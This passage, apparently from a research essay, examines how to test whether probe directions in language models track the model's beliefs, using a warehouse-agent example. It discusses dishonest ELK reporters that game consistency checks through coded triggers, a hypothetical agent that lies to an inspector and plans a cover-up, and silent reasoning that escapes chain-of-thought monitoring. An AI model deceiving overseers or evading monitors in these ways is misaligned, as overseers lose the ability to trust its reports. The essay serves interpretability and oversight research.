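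Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. The first assumption fails when the crate is closed and the camera is doctored. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions, so the result also covers environments with hidden facts. Still, these theorems concern how the world responds to actions, whereas the emptiness of crate 14 is a single temporary fact. They also recover the information from the agent's choices, so they don't show whether any one place in its activations holds it.

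A behavioral check comes closer to the single fact. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for the probability of a hidden state and for an action, then tests whether the action helps predict the state, given the stated probability. If it does, agents that act more or less rationally must "know more than they say". Suppose the warehouse agent gives many crates a 30% chance of being empty, and the ones it reorders turn out to be empty more often than the others. Its orders then depend on something its reports leave out, which would be a good reason to run the flipping experiment with orders as one of the consumers.

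### Facts without a place, and facts without a truth tag

Premise 2 requires the model to store a variable that the experimenter can flip, and it may not store one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it read about people putting objects into boxes and moving them around. The activation at the final token did not consistently encode what was in all the boxes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar with texts that give colors to two objects. When a later sentence mentioned one of the objects, a probe recovered that object's colors only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Their explanation is that the model retrieves the color from the original sentence when a later step depends on it.

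The warehouse agent might likewise hold no running list of crates and look up crate 14 only when it has to predict the weight. If so, an experimenter who pushes the activations too early or at the wrong token would see no effect. This problem doesn't seem fatal, because the experimenter can try pushing them at several different points.

A more serious objection is that the model may use the fact without using any tag that marks a sentence as true. To predict the weight, the agent needs to know what is in the crate, but it doesn't need to know that a sentence about the crate is true. It might store the contents in one form, use them for the weight and the order, and compare a sentence with them only when somebody asks for a verdict. Flipping the truth tag would then change the verdict and leave the weight at 12 kg, even if the tag perfectly matched what the agent believes about the warehouse.

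In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) show that facts can be decoded in this form. When their 13-billion-parameter model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", some probes identify the names and others the occupations. Another measure finds which name the model has bound to which occupation. The procedure never tests whether a sentence is true. They also tried it with prompt injections, backdoors and gender bias, all of which led the model to misreport what it had read. In these cases, the decoded facts were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were.

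Interventions also provide evidence. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han gave models texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small set of directions that controls which color the model gives for Anna's belief. Copying the activation along these directions from an example with a different color changed the answer to that color. The same directions controlled the answer about the real cup nearly as well, at 89–95% of full strength. So the part of the activation that carries the color doesn't separate belief from reality. A different set of directions, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with the color Anna believes or the real one.

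A linear probe at the color word still identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the one about reality. Someone who had only the probe might have concluded that the model stores each color with a tag and uses the tag to answer. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and the texts are very simple, but I see no reason why this mistake would be less likely with truth tags.

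The best reply is to use tasks where the agent must decide whether to rely on a claim. Suppose the night shift has left the note "Crate 14 was refilled at six", and the agent rejects it because the log has no record of a delivery. Something must then keep the note's content out of the agent's calculations, and a truth tag could do that. If it does, changing the note's tag from false to true should make the agent raise its predicted weight for the crate to 212 kg and cancel the order.

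*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) offers some support for this. Moving a premise's representation along a direction that separates true from false statements partly determined where related statements fell along that direction. So changing the tag on one sentence can change the tags on others, although a change in another tag is not itself a changed order. Context that should have been irrelevant also shifted the statements considerably, so the tags do not reflect only what follows from what.

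The truth-tag objection shows that a failed test doesn't establish that a candidate direction merely drives the agent's reports. A candidate with no effect on the weight or the order may still accurately summarize the agent's world model, though it wouldn't count as a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The objection doesn't affect what the experimenter can infer from a passed test. The experimenter could also directly flip the agent's representation of the crate's contents, but a direction for "empty" and "full" doesn't help with statements about anything other than containers.

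### When other people's beliefs are useful

Premise 3 fails for any task that involves predicting people. Suppose the agent has to predict whether the inspector will sign the stock report, which lists crate 14 as full. The inspector will sign if the crate looks full on camera, so the agent predicts correctly by using its human-simulation feature. Flipping that feature should change the prediction to "won't sign".

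An experimenter who knows about the doctored camera can see that this is the wrong feature. The inspector would sign whether or not the crate was empty, so flipping the agent's belief about the crate should make no difference. But if the camera works, or if the experimenter wrongly thinks it does, an empty crate should lead to an unsigned report. The change then looks content-appropriate, and the human-simulation feature passes as the world-model feature. Persuasion has the same problem, because to convince a manager to buy more pumps, the agent has to start from what the manager believes.

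Even predicting a physical instrument's readings can favor the wrong feature if that instrument is the one that misleads people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions to the SmartVault problem, considers rewarding a reporter for answers that help a person predict future video. This favors the human simulator, because someone told that crate 14 is full will correctly expect the camera to keep showing a full crate, while someone told the truth will wrongly expect to see an empty one. For the same reason, the next camera picture would be a bad consumer for our test. The scale is a good one because the tampering doesn't affect it.

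So the test needs tasks whose results depend on the crate, not on anyone's opinion of it. This is a considerable restriction for language models, because they learn largely by predicting what people write. The agent may also treat people's beliefs as evidence. If it had no picking log, it might predict 212 kg because the foreman thinks the crate is full, and flipping its representation of the foreman's belief would then change the predicted weight. The experimenter therefore has to choose cases where the person is wrong and the agent has better evidence.

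A report-driving feature can also affect tasks through what the agent writes. Suppose the echoing agent writes "Crate 14: full" in its notes and reads them later when it places orders. Flipping the feature changes the note, and therefore the order. The experimenter can exclude such effects by keeping the written text the same when flipping the feature.

When no such text comes in between, reports and tasks can depend on different directions. Steele and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. Changing the activations along the directions that control the reported color always changed the report but never changed the recipient. In Falcon3, another small model, the same kind of change also altered the recipient about half the time. So premise 3 is sometimes true for reports, but an experimenter has to check it for each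 model.

### Damage that looks like dependence

A large enough disturbance will change almost any output, so a changed decision doesn't by itself show that the model depended on its reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or hold back, cutting off a model's reasoning text changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format. The content did matter somewhat, since keeping the first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler alone did.

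One remedy is to decide beforehand what the new result should be. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with known target answers and measures how often the model switches to the target, rather than how much worse it performs. In the warehouse example, the target is 212 kg, and a prediction of 97 kg would suggest damage.

The order is a weaker consumer because it has only two possible values. A damaged agent might stop ordering, which is also what an agent should do if it believes the crate is full. The experimenter can guard against this by starting with a full crate and flipping the other way. General damage is unlikely to make an agent order 40 pumps when it would otherwise order none.

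Pushing in a random direction can also produce the expected answer by accident when there are few possible answers, though it is less likely to produce a predicted weight. In Steele and colleagues' experiments with four colors, pushing along the difference of means switched the model's choice to the expected color in 48% of cases. Twenty random directions of the same length did so in 16% to 58% of cases, so the difference of means was no better than chance. Compared with only one random direction, it could have looked very good or quite useless.

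A flip might also create the dependence it appears to reveal. The Alignment Research Center discusses a proposal in which the experimenter makes the smallest change to the predictor that alters one of the reporter's answers, reruns the computation, and checks that the other answers are plausible consequences. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by monitoring a part of the predictor that normally never changes. If that part does change, the reporter treats it as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the crate were full", and answers as a person would in that case. Its answers would be consistent with one another without showing what the predictor represents.

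The weight and the order are better evidence than a set of matching answers, because the reporter doesn't produce them. A model is also unlikely to develop such a mechanism unless someone trains it to pass the test. Experimenters can also check that the model uses a feature when nobody has pushed it. Steele and colleagues did this for the directions that select between belief and reality. When they removed the relevant directions from otherwise undisturbed runs of OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about the character's belief fell from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. With controls like these, damage is mainly a reason to choose tasks with specific and varied results.

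### Suppositions and roles

Someone asks the agent, "If crate 14 were full, what would the scale read?" The right answer is 212 kg, and the agent can give it without believing that the crate is full. So the agent may have a variable for what to assume in the current task. Flipping this variable would change the predicted weight in the right way, so the variable would pass the test without being a belief.

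The obvious reply is to add a task that depends on what the agent believes, not on what it is asked to suppose. Suppose the prompt asks what the crate would weigh if it were full, then tells the agent to place today's orders. Without intervention, the agent should answer 212 kg and order pumps. Flipping its belief about the crate should cancel the order without changing the hypothetical weight. If its assumption is flipped instead, the agent should answer 12 kg and still order pumps.

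This requires the model to distinguish the two. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, directions that controlled the answer for a hypothetical also largely controlled it for beliefs, past events and other alternatives to the present reality. A direction found with suppositions is therefore likely to work also for beliefs that the model attributes to other people. The model seems to represent reality more separately. The directions that made a model answer from reality were nearly at right angles to those that made it answer from a character's belief, and using one set in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect.

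Roles are harder to deal with, because a model can play one for a whole conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to general questions. They trained the direction to keep working even when the prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterward, false answers about chakras were on the factual side and true ones were on the non-factual side, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been.

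In another replayed conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The representations switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A story clearly labeled as science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge has probably not changed. They did not establish whether these representations affect what the model does. In a separate experiment, though, steering at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects on the model's behavior. An experimenter who identifies the "true" direction in ordinary text may therefore steer the model the wrong way once it is playing a role.

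Suppose the warehouse agent is playing a clerk in a training exercise in which crate 14 is full. It tells the inspector "full", predicts a weight of 212 kg and orders nothing. Flipping the relevant feature would change all three, whether the feature tracks what the agent takes to be true or only what is true in the exercise. Adding more tasks from the exercise wouldn't distinguish these possibilities. The agent's orders for the actual warehouse could, if it also has to deal with that warehouse, but no task could if the role covers everything the agent does.

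Supposition with clear limits is therefore a reason to choose tasks carefully, but if the model is playing a role without limits, we can't infer that it believes what the feature represents. We can conclude only that the feature represents what the model takes as given in these tasks. This is still useful for predicting what the agent will do, and it might be all that belief amounts to for a model that never leaves a role. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should perhaps remain stable as new information enters a conversation, but they leave open how much stability to require.

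### The liar who has to plan

Lying is a favorable case for this test, although it might seem the hardest case for any test of belief. Suppose the agent helped someone steal the pumps and, to hide the loss, tells the inspector that crate 14 is full. It would say the same if the crate were full, so flipping its belief doesn't change the report, and the usual test detects no effect.

The rest of the plan depends on the truth. The agent has to send the crate around the scale, find a reason not to open it, and get replacement pumps delivered before the audit. An agent that believed its own story would let the forklift put the crate on the scale, and the 12 kg reading would show that the crate was empty. If an experimenter flips the agent's belief from "empty" to "full", the agent should stop avoiding the scale, cancel the delivery and predict 212 kg.

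The liar also needs to know what the inspector believes. If the experimenter flips the human-simulation feature so that the inspector seems to suspect an empty crate, the agent might give up the denial and invent a delayed shipment. Because the details of a cover-up depend on both features, a change in those details doesn't show which feature the experimenter flipped. The experimenter can tell from the weight the agent predicts for the crate, as long as the agent makes that prediction for its own planning and doesn't tell the inspector. None of this helps with an agent that has only learned to say "full" to every inspector, because that lie takes no planning.

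## Reasoning steps that depend on a truth direction

To plan a cover-up, the agent has to reason from "crate 14 is empty" to "the scale will read 12 kg", and then conclude that the crate must not go near the scale. If a truth direction represents the agent's belief about the crate, flipping the first claim along that direction should change the claims that follow from it.

Testing whether a reasoning step depends on a truth direction requires a premise, a question whose answer depends on it, and an intervention applied only to the premise. For example, the premise could be that a worker took the last pumps out of crate 14, and the question, later in the prompt, could be whether two people can lift the crate. The experimenter shifts the activations at the premise's full stop along the truth direction, to flip whether the model treats the premise as true, and does not intervene on the question's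 tokens. Intervening on those tokens too could change the answer directly, so a changed answer would not show that the model had reasoned from the premise.

The conclusion should then change as logic requires, which is often less than a full reversal. "Rex is a poodle" implies "Rex is a dog", but Rex could be a dog of another breed. Flipping the premise from true to false should therefore make "Rex is a dog" less certain without making it false. It should also make "Rex is a cat" somewhat more likely, and it shouldn't affect "Rex was born in May".

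### Moving a premise and reading the conclusion

Schouten and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used two collections of sentences in which premises support or contradict a later hypothesis. The first, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. If "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, "The children are wet" should be correct too. The second, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions with facts that help answer them. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the northern winter support "December" and contradict "June".

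Each prompt states that the premises are correct or incorrect, then states the same about the hypothesis. The researchers read the activation at the final word. Since every hypothesis comes in both versions, they combined the probe's two outputs into one probability:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + p^+ - p^-\right)$$

Here $p^+$ is the output for the version ending in "correct" and $p^-$ is the output for the one ending in "incorrect". Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.85.

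The study compared logistic regression, the difference of means, contrast-consistent search and a new variant, contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a boundary across which the two versions of each hypothesis are mirror images. The table gives average probabilities for three of these methods, using Llama-2-13B on EntailmentBank and probes trained on hypotheses without premises. The average probability for a hypothesis on its own was 0.50.

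| Method | Accuracy | Supported, premises "correct" | Supported, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted, premises "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Difference of means | 94% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Contrast-consistent reflection | 94% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The premises shift the hypotheses in the right direction, but nonsense shifts them too. When the researchers replaced the premises with random letters, such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", the hypotheses shifted 1.5 to 1.8 times as far on these probes as they did with the real premises. Probes trained with premises present did better, with nonsense shifting the hypotheses 0.5 to 0.8 times as far as real premises did. A flipping experiment therefore needs unrelated premises as a control, because a hypothesis may shift only in response to a change in the text before it.

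Schouten and colleagues intervened by shifting Llama-2-13B's representations of EntailmentBank premises towards false in layers 8 to 14. They applied the shift at the word "correct" after each premise and at the full stop after it, using the same distance for every method. They then used the same direction to read the probability of the hypothesis. Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. For comparison, rewriting the prompt to call the premises incorrect lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by 9 to 28 points, depending on the probe.

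Logistic regression had a smaller effect than the other two methods, although it classifies the hypotheses about as accurately. Marks and Tegmark found the same contrast when they measured the 13-billion-parameter model's answers.

These results fit the idea that the model reasons from the premise's position along the direction. But the pushes could also have moved both kinds of hypothesis closer to 0.50 just by damaging the model's information about the premises. The weaker effect of the logistic regression direction counts against this explanation, since pushes of equal length should do roughly equal damage.

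Pushing the premises the other way, from false to true, is a better check. If the text calls the premises incorrect, damaging their representations can only bring a supported hypothesis's score to about 0.50, while flipping them to true should raise it well above that. Schouten and colleagues also pushed in this direction and take the whole experiment as evidence that the model uses the premise's position along the truth direction.

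Because the experimenters intervened at the word "correct", later layers may have processed the premise as one that the text says is false, as if the experimenters had edited the prompt. Whether this counts as changing a belief depends on how far the model believes what the text says.

### Trusting the text or its own view

Suppose a prompt marks the premise "New York is in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect. A model might follow the prompt and assign "December" a lower probability than if the prompt had affirmed the premise. Or it might rely on what it learned in training and assign "December" the same probability in both cases.

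Schouten and colleagues define an error score for each policy. Let $P_0$ be the probability of the hypothesis on its own, $P_a$ its probability after the text affirms the premise, and $P_d$ its probability after the text denies it. Then

$$E_{\text{text}} = \max\left\{\frac{P_d - P_0}{P_a - P_0},\ 0\right\} \qquad E_{\text{own}} = \left|\frac{P_d - P_a}{P_a - P_0}\right|$$

If a model relies on the text, $E_{\text{text}}$ should be 0, because denying a supporting premise should never make the hypothesis more probable than it is without the premise. If the model relies on its own view of the premise instead, $E_{\text{own}}$ should be 0, because what the text says about the premise shouldn't matter. No model can score zero on both. The next table uses invented figures with $P_0 = 0.5$ and $P_a = 0.8$.

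| Behavior | $P_d$ | $E_{\text{text}}$ | $E_{\text{own}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the text | 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Trusts its own view | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhere in between | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With difference-of-means probes trained with premises present, Llama-2-13B had an $E_{\text{text}}$ of 0.07 and an $E_{\text{own}}$ of 1.33 on EntailmentBank. On SNLI, the scores were 0.89 and 0.13. Taken literally, these scores mean that the model relies on the text about science, even though it has its own knowledge of the subject, but relies on its own prior judgment about pictures it has never seen.

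One would expect the reverse. For the pictures, the likelier explanation is that the denial has little effect. Supported hypotheses averaged 0.94 when the text affirmed the description and 0.86 when the text denied it. Perhaps any mention of children playing in water pushes "The children are wet" towards true.

The researchers also compared two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, and found that the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions were more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when its own evaluation goes against them. If so, a truth direction in a chat model may partly reflect what has been asserted in the conversation. An experimenter could test this with assertions that the model has good reason to reject, such as the night shift's note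 about refilling crate 14.

### Other people's beliefs have consequences too

A direction could pass this test perfectly and still be the human-simulation feature, because an observer's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's. An inspector who thinks crate 14 is full also thinks two people could not lift it, so flipping the feature at the first claim should also change its value at the second.

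Measuring the conclusion along the same direction as the push makes this problem worse, because a direction for the inspector's beliefs then only has to be self-consistent. Schouten and colleagues left out texts that mention particular people, but they acknowledge that commonly held beliefs are hard to separate from the model's own. They also cite Zhu, Zhang and Wang, who used linear probes to decode both what a character in a short story believes and what is true in the story, so a model can evidently represent both.

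The model's calculation of the crate's weight would again be a better consumer. Many models write out such calculations in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. The experimenter could flip a premise and check whether the text leads from the flipped premise to the right new conclusion. But a model can also write such text after it has already reached its conclusion.

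### Reasoning written to fit an answer

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In the others, the models judged whether sentences about sports were plausible, judged whether social behavior was acceptable, or made simple logical deductions.

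Researchers took the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning, and used the difference of means to find a direction separating activations that preceded a "yes" answer from those that preceded a "no". On most tasks, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9, but on logical deduction the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy the most on logical deduction. For example, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 65% without a chain of thought to 90% with one.

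Then they steered the model along the learned direction at every token it generated. This changed correct answers to wrong ones in over half of the cases. Random directions of the same length also changed many answers, and at high strengths their flip rate approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The learned direction was consistently more effective, especially in the larger models, where random directions changed fewer answers.

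Steering changed the reasoning as well as the answers, and not always sensibly. In one question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, Mel finished above Ada, and the model had to judge whether Ada could have come first. A steered Qwen model reversed the second fact, writing that Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. In another case, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

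Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises like the one about Mel fit the new answer too well to come from a model that can no longer reason, and that in cases like the limes, the answer changes without any support from the text. Both arguments seem right for the cases they describe, but those cases may be a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered texts, another language model judged that 47 had false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. This much incoherence suggests that steering damaged the model's ability to reason.

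A model may lean towards an answer from the start and still change it if its written reasoning points to another. The researchers replaced some of the models' reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer. This changed between 52% and 78% of the answers on the anachronism task, where the early prediction was almost perfect, and between 10% and 38% on questions about social behavior.

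A model may write reasoning to support an answer it has already settled on, which is a serious confound for any test of whether written reasoning depends on a truth direction. Suppose an experimenter flips the feature that drives the warehouse agent's reports from "empty" to "full". The agent writes that the night shift refilled crate 14 at six, so the crate weighs 212 kg. The agent may have settled on "full" first and then found a premise to support it, even though the text looks like reasoning from a changed belief.

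One remedy is to flip the premise before the question appears, when the agent can't yet have chosen an answer, and to stop pushing before it starts to write. Another is to ask several questions that call for different answers. If the agent's belief about crate 14 changes from "empty" to "full", its answer to "Is crate 14 full?" should change to "yes", and its answer to "Could crate 14 take another 40 pumps?" should change to "no". A direction that only favors "yes" would push both answers toward "yes".

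The confound may be weaker in models trained with rewards to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and steering had almost no effect on its answers, even for anachronisms, where the early activation still predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. They speculate that such models rely more on what they write, although a different way of steering might have worked.

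### Which written steps matter

Long chains of thought contain many steps that the answer doesn't depend on. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this one step at a time by slightly changing the numbers in a step and recording how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

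$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

The second measurement detects steps that matter only as a backup. Suppose a model checks its own calculation. If the calculation is intact, spoiling the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the calculation contains errors, the model might reach the right answer only because of the check, and spoiling it might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, $(0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26$, so the check contributes to the answer.

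Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of the decorative steps, the model appears to check its work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The method changes only numbers, so it is best suited to mathematics.

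Before running a flipping test, the experimenter should change the claim in the text and confirm that the answer changes. If the answer doesn't depend on the step containing the claim, flipping it should have no effect, even if the direction represents exactly what the model believes.

Zhao and colleagues also found a direction that controls whether a model uses a step. They took cases in which a model reached the right answer despite an error they had inserted into one step, and pushed that step along the direction. On one set of contest problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then followed the error and answered wrongly in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction. For Llama-3.1, the figures were 18% and 4%. In cases where an error had misled the Qwen model, pushing the other way made it disregard the error 56% of the time, compared with 27% for a random direction. All these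 figures are for the layer where the push worked best.

Ignoring a premise can look like disbelieving it. Suppose the agent reads that a worker took the last pumps out of crate 14 and also has yesterday's stock list, which shows 40 pumps there. The agent will conclude that the crate is full whether a push makes it reject the sentence or just overlook it.

A different prompt can distinguish overlooking a premise from believing it is false. Suppose the prompt states that exactly one of crates 14 and 15 is empty, and then that the empty one is crate 14. An agent that overlooks the second statement can only guess which crate is empty, while one that believes it is false should conclude that crate 15 is. This prompt would also address the worry about damage in Schouten and colleagues' experiment, because a damaged premise gives the agent no reason to prefer crate 15.

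### When the answer takes shape

The best questions for such a test are those the model can't answer before it reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains of thought. At each point, they used a trained probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

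On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the immediate answer were highly accurate from the start, well before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

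The models' reasoning wasn't just for show, even on questions where much of the text was redundant. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the expected answer.

These comparisons don't show that the model used what the probe read, since Boppana and colleagues didn't alter any activations. But an experimenter can use their method to screen questions before flipping a premise, discarding any whose conclusion is already decodable.

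They also found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. The successful probe combined information from many tokens. A single push at one token may therefore fail to affect a conclusion that develops over a long text.

### Features shared by reasoning and direct answers

A model can often reach the same answer with or without a chain of thought, but it may not use the same internal features both times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether it does in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to concepts people can describe.

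The researchers recorded which features were active at the answer when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Then they removed the features shared by both runs from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing the shared features had a large effect. Removing the same number of unshared features had almost none, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning showed that they were important there too.

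The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finding the same truth direction active during both reasoning and a direct answer would therefore be weak evidence that both depend on it.

Wang and colleagues only removed features, so they showed that the answers depended on those features, but not that changing a feature's content leads to the right new conclusion. They also tested only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, leaving out cases where the written reasoning changed the answer. However, they found that some of the shared features that mattered most to the answer corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning, which bears directly on how to test a truth direction.

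### Reasoning that never appears in the text

Models can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, measures this with mathematics problems that a model must solve without showing its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve would take the same student about six minutes.

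This ability will probably keep growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to how well a model predicts text after its initial training and to some changes in architecture. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

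A good student could plan around a warehouse scale in less than forty minutes. An agent could work out the cover-up without writing it down, and then write only "Route B is less busy this morning". A test that looked for the effects of a flip in the agent's written reasoning would find nothing about the crate, and might reject the direction that carries the agent's belief about the crate.

Experimenters should therefore also flip premises when the model has to answer immediately. The question should take several steps, such as whether a trolley with a 150 kg limit can carry crates 14 and 15 together, given the contents of both. The model writes only "yes" or "no", so it can't add reasoning afterwards to fit its answer. If crate 15 weighs 100 kg, flipping crate 14 from empty to full should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If crate 15 weighs 200 kg, the answer should stay "no". A direction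 that only makes "no" more likely would pass both tests, so the experimenter should also ask whether the load exceeds the limit, which reverses the answers.

A failed test is also harder to diagnose when the model reasons silently. If the answer doesn't change, the flip may not have affected the premise, or the model may have failed at an intermediate step, and there is no text to show which. Swapping an intermediate concept that the model never writes down can help locate the failure, much as editing an agent's reasoning text can when the agent writes out its steps. Only the developer can do this with a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, because nobody else has access to its activations.

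## Predictions of observations that depend on the model's picture of the world

An agent asked what the warehouse scale will read has to answer with a number, even if it writes down no reasoning. The scale's actual reading then shows whether the number was right.

The SmartVault problem also starts with prediction, because its predictor has to forecast footage from a camera that a thief may have tampered with. If the thief puts a printed screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, a predictor that took no account of the screen would predict footage of the theft and fail to predict the rip. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a predictor that forecasts such footage correctly must in some sense "know" about the tampering, regardless of what its reporter outputs.

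They explain this using a predictor that works as a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. If it predicts that a camera will show a diamond because it expects a thief to tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the probabilities of its variables. They expect real predictors to be much messier.

The argument doesn't establish where the information is, or whether it lies along a single direction. It also works only if the tampering affects the footage. If a camera shows the same still picture whatever happens, a predictor can learn to predict that picture. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests probing where the model forms its prediction of the measurements, since information found there is more likely to be relevant to the prediction.

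Christiano and colleagues also list informal signs that a model knows a fact, and two of them resemble a flipping test. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably correlate with the fact, and that correlation should improve the model's predictions. In the warehouse example, flipping such a feature would produce a prediction that is right for a full crate but worse for the actual, empty one.

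"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also proposes penalizing a reporter according to how much computation the predictor needs to produce the variables that the reporter reads. The predictor computes the variables for the diamond before it produces the forecast footage, so a direct translator can read earlier variables than a human simulator, which needs the footage. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, would stop it from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

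Their counterexample is a skilled thief who doctors the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is doctored, it can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early could output "safe" at that point. Choosing among truth directions by how early they appear in a model's layers would be risky for the same reason.

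### Answers that a second system has to use

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for getting honest answers from such a predictor. In the largest group of prize-winning proposals, a second AI system uses the reporter's answers for a task, such as predicting future observations or defending a sensor, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. Rewarding answers just for varying with the predictor's state would not be enough, because a human simulator could use that state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the footage. Such stories should be hard for a second system with limited computing power to use.

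In the version by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, the answers are the only route to the prediction:

1. The reporter takes in the first half of the video.
2. A separate predictor, which cannot see the video, asks the reporter questions in ordinary language.
3. The predictor uses the answers to forecast the second half.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make this forecast accurate. The predictor learns by trial and error which questions to ask.
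5. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to theirs.

Suppose the predictor queries the reporter about whether anything stands between the camera and the diamond. A reporter that imitates a viewer of the first half outputs "no", so the forecast doesn't include the screen ripping. A direct translator can output "a printed screen with a loose corner", which makes the rip predictable. Training should therefore favor direct translation whenever a good forecast requires facts that a viewer would miss.

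However, a more elaborate human simulator could use more computation to work out the whole video first, then answer as someone who had watched it to the end. This reporter would mention the screen, because the viewer eventually sees it rip. But if the screen never rips, the reporter could say "the diamond is safe" and the forecast would still be right, as with the doctored camera in the warehouse.

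The reporter could also encode hidden information in its answers. "The diamond is there" might mean that the left corner of the screen is loose, and "Yes, it's there" might mean that the right corner is. Or the predictor might query the reporter for the input. The forecast would then depend on the answers but not on what they mean in English.

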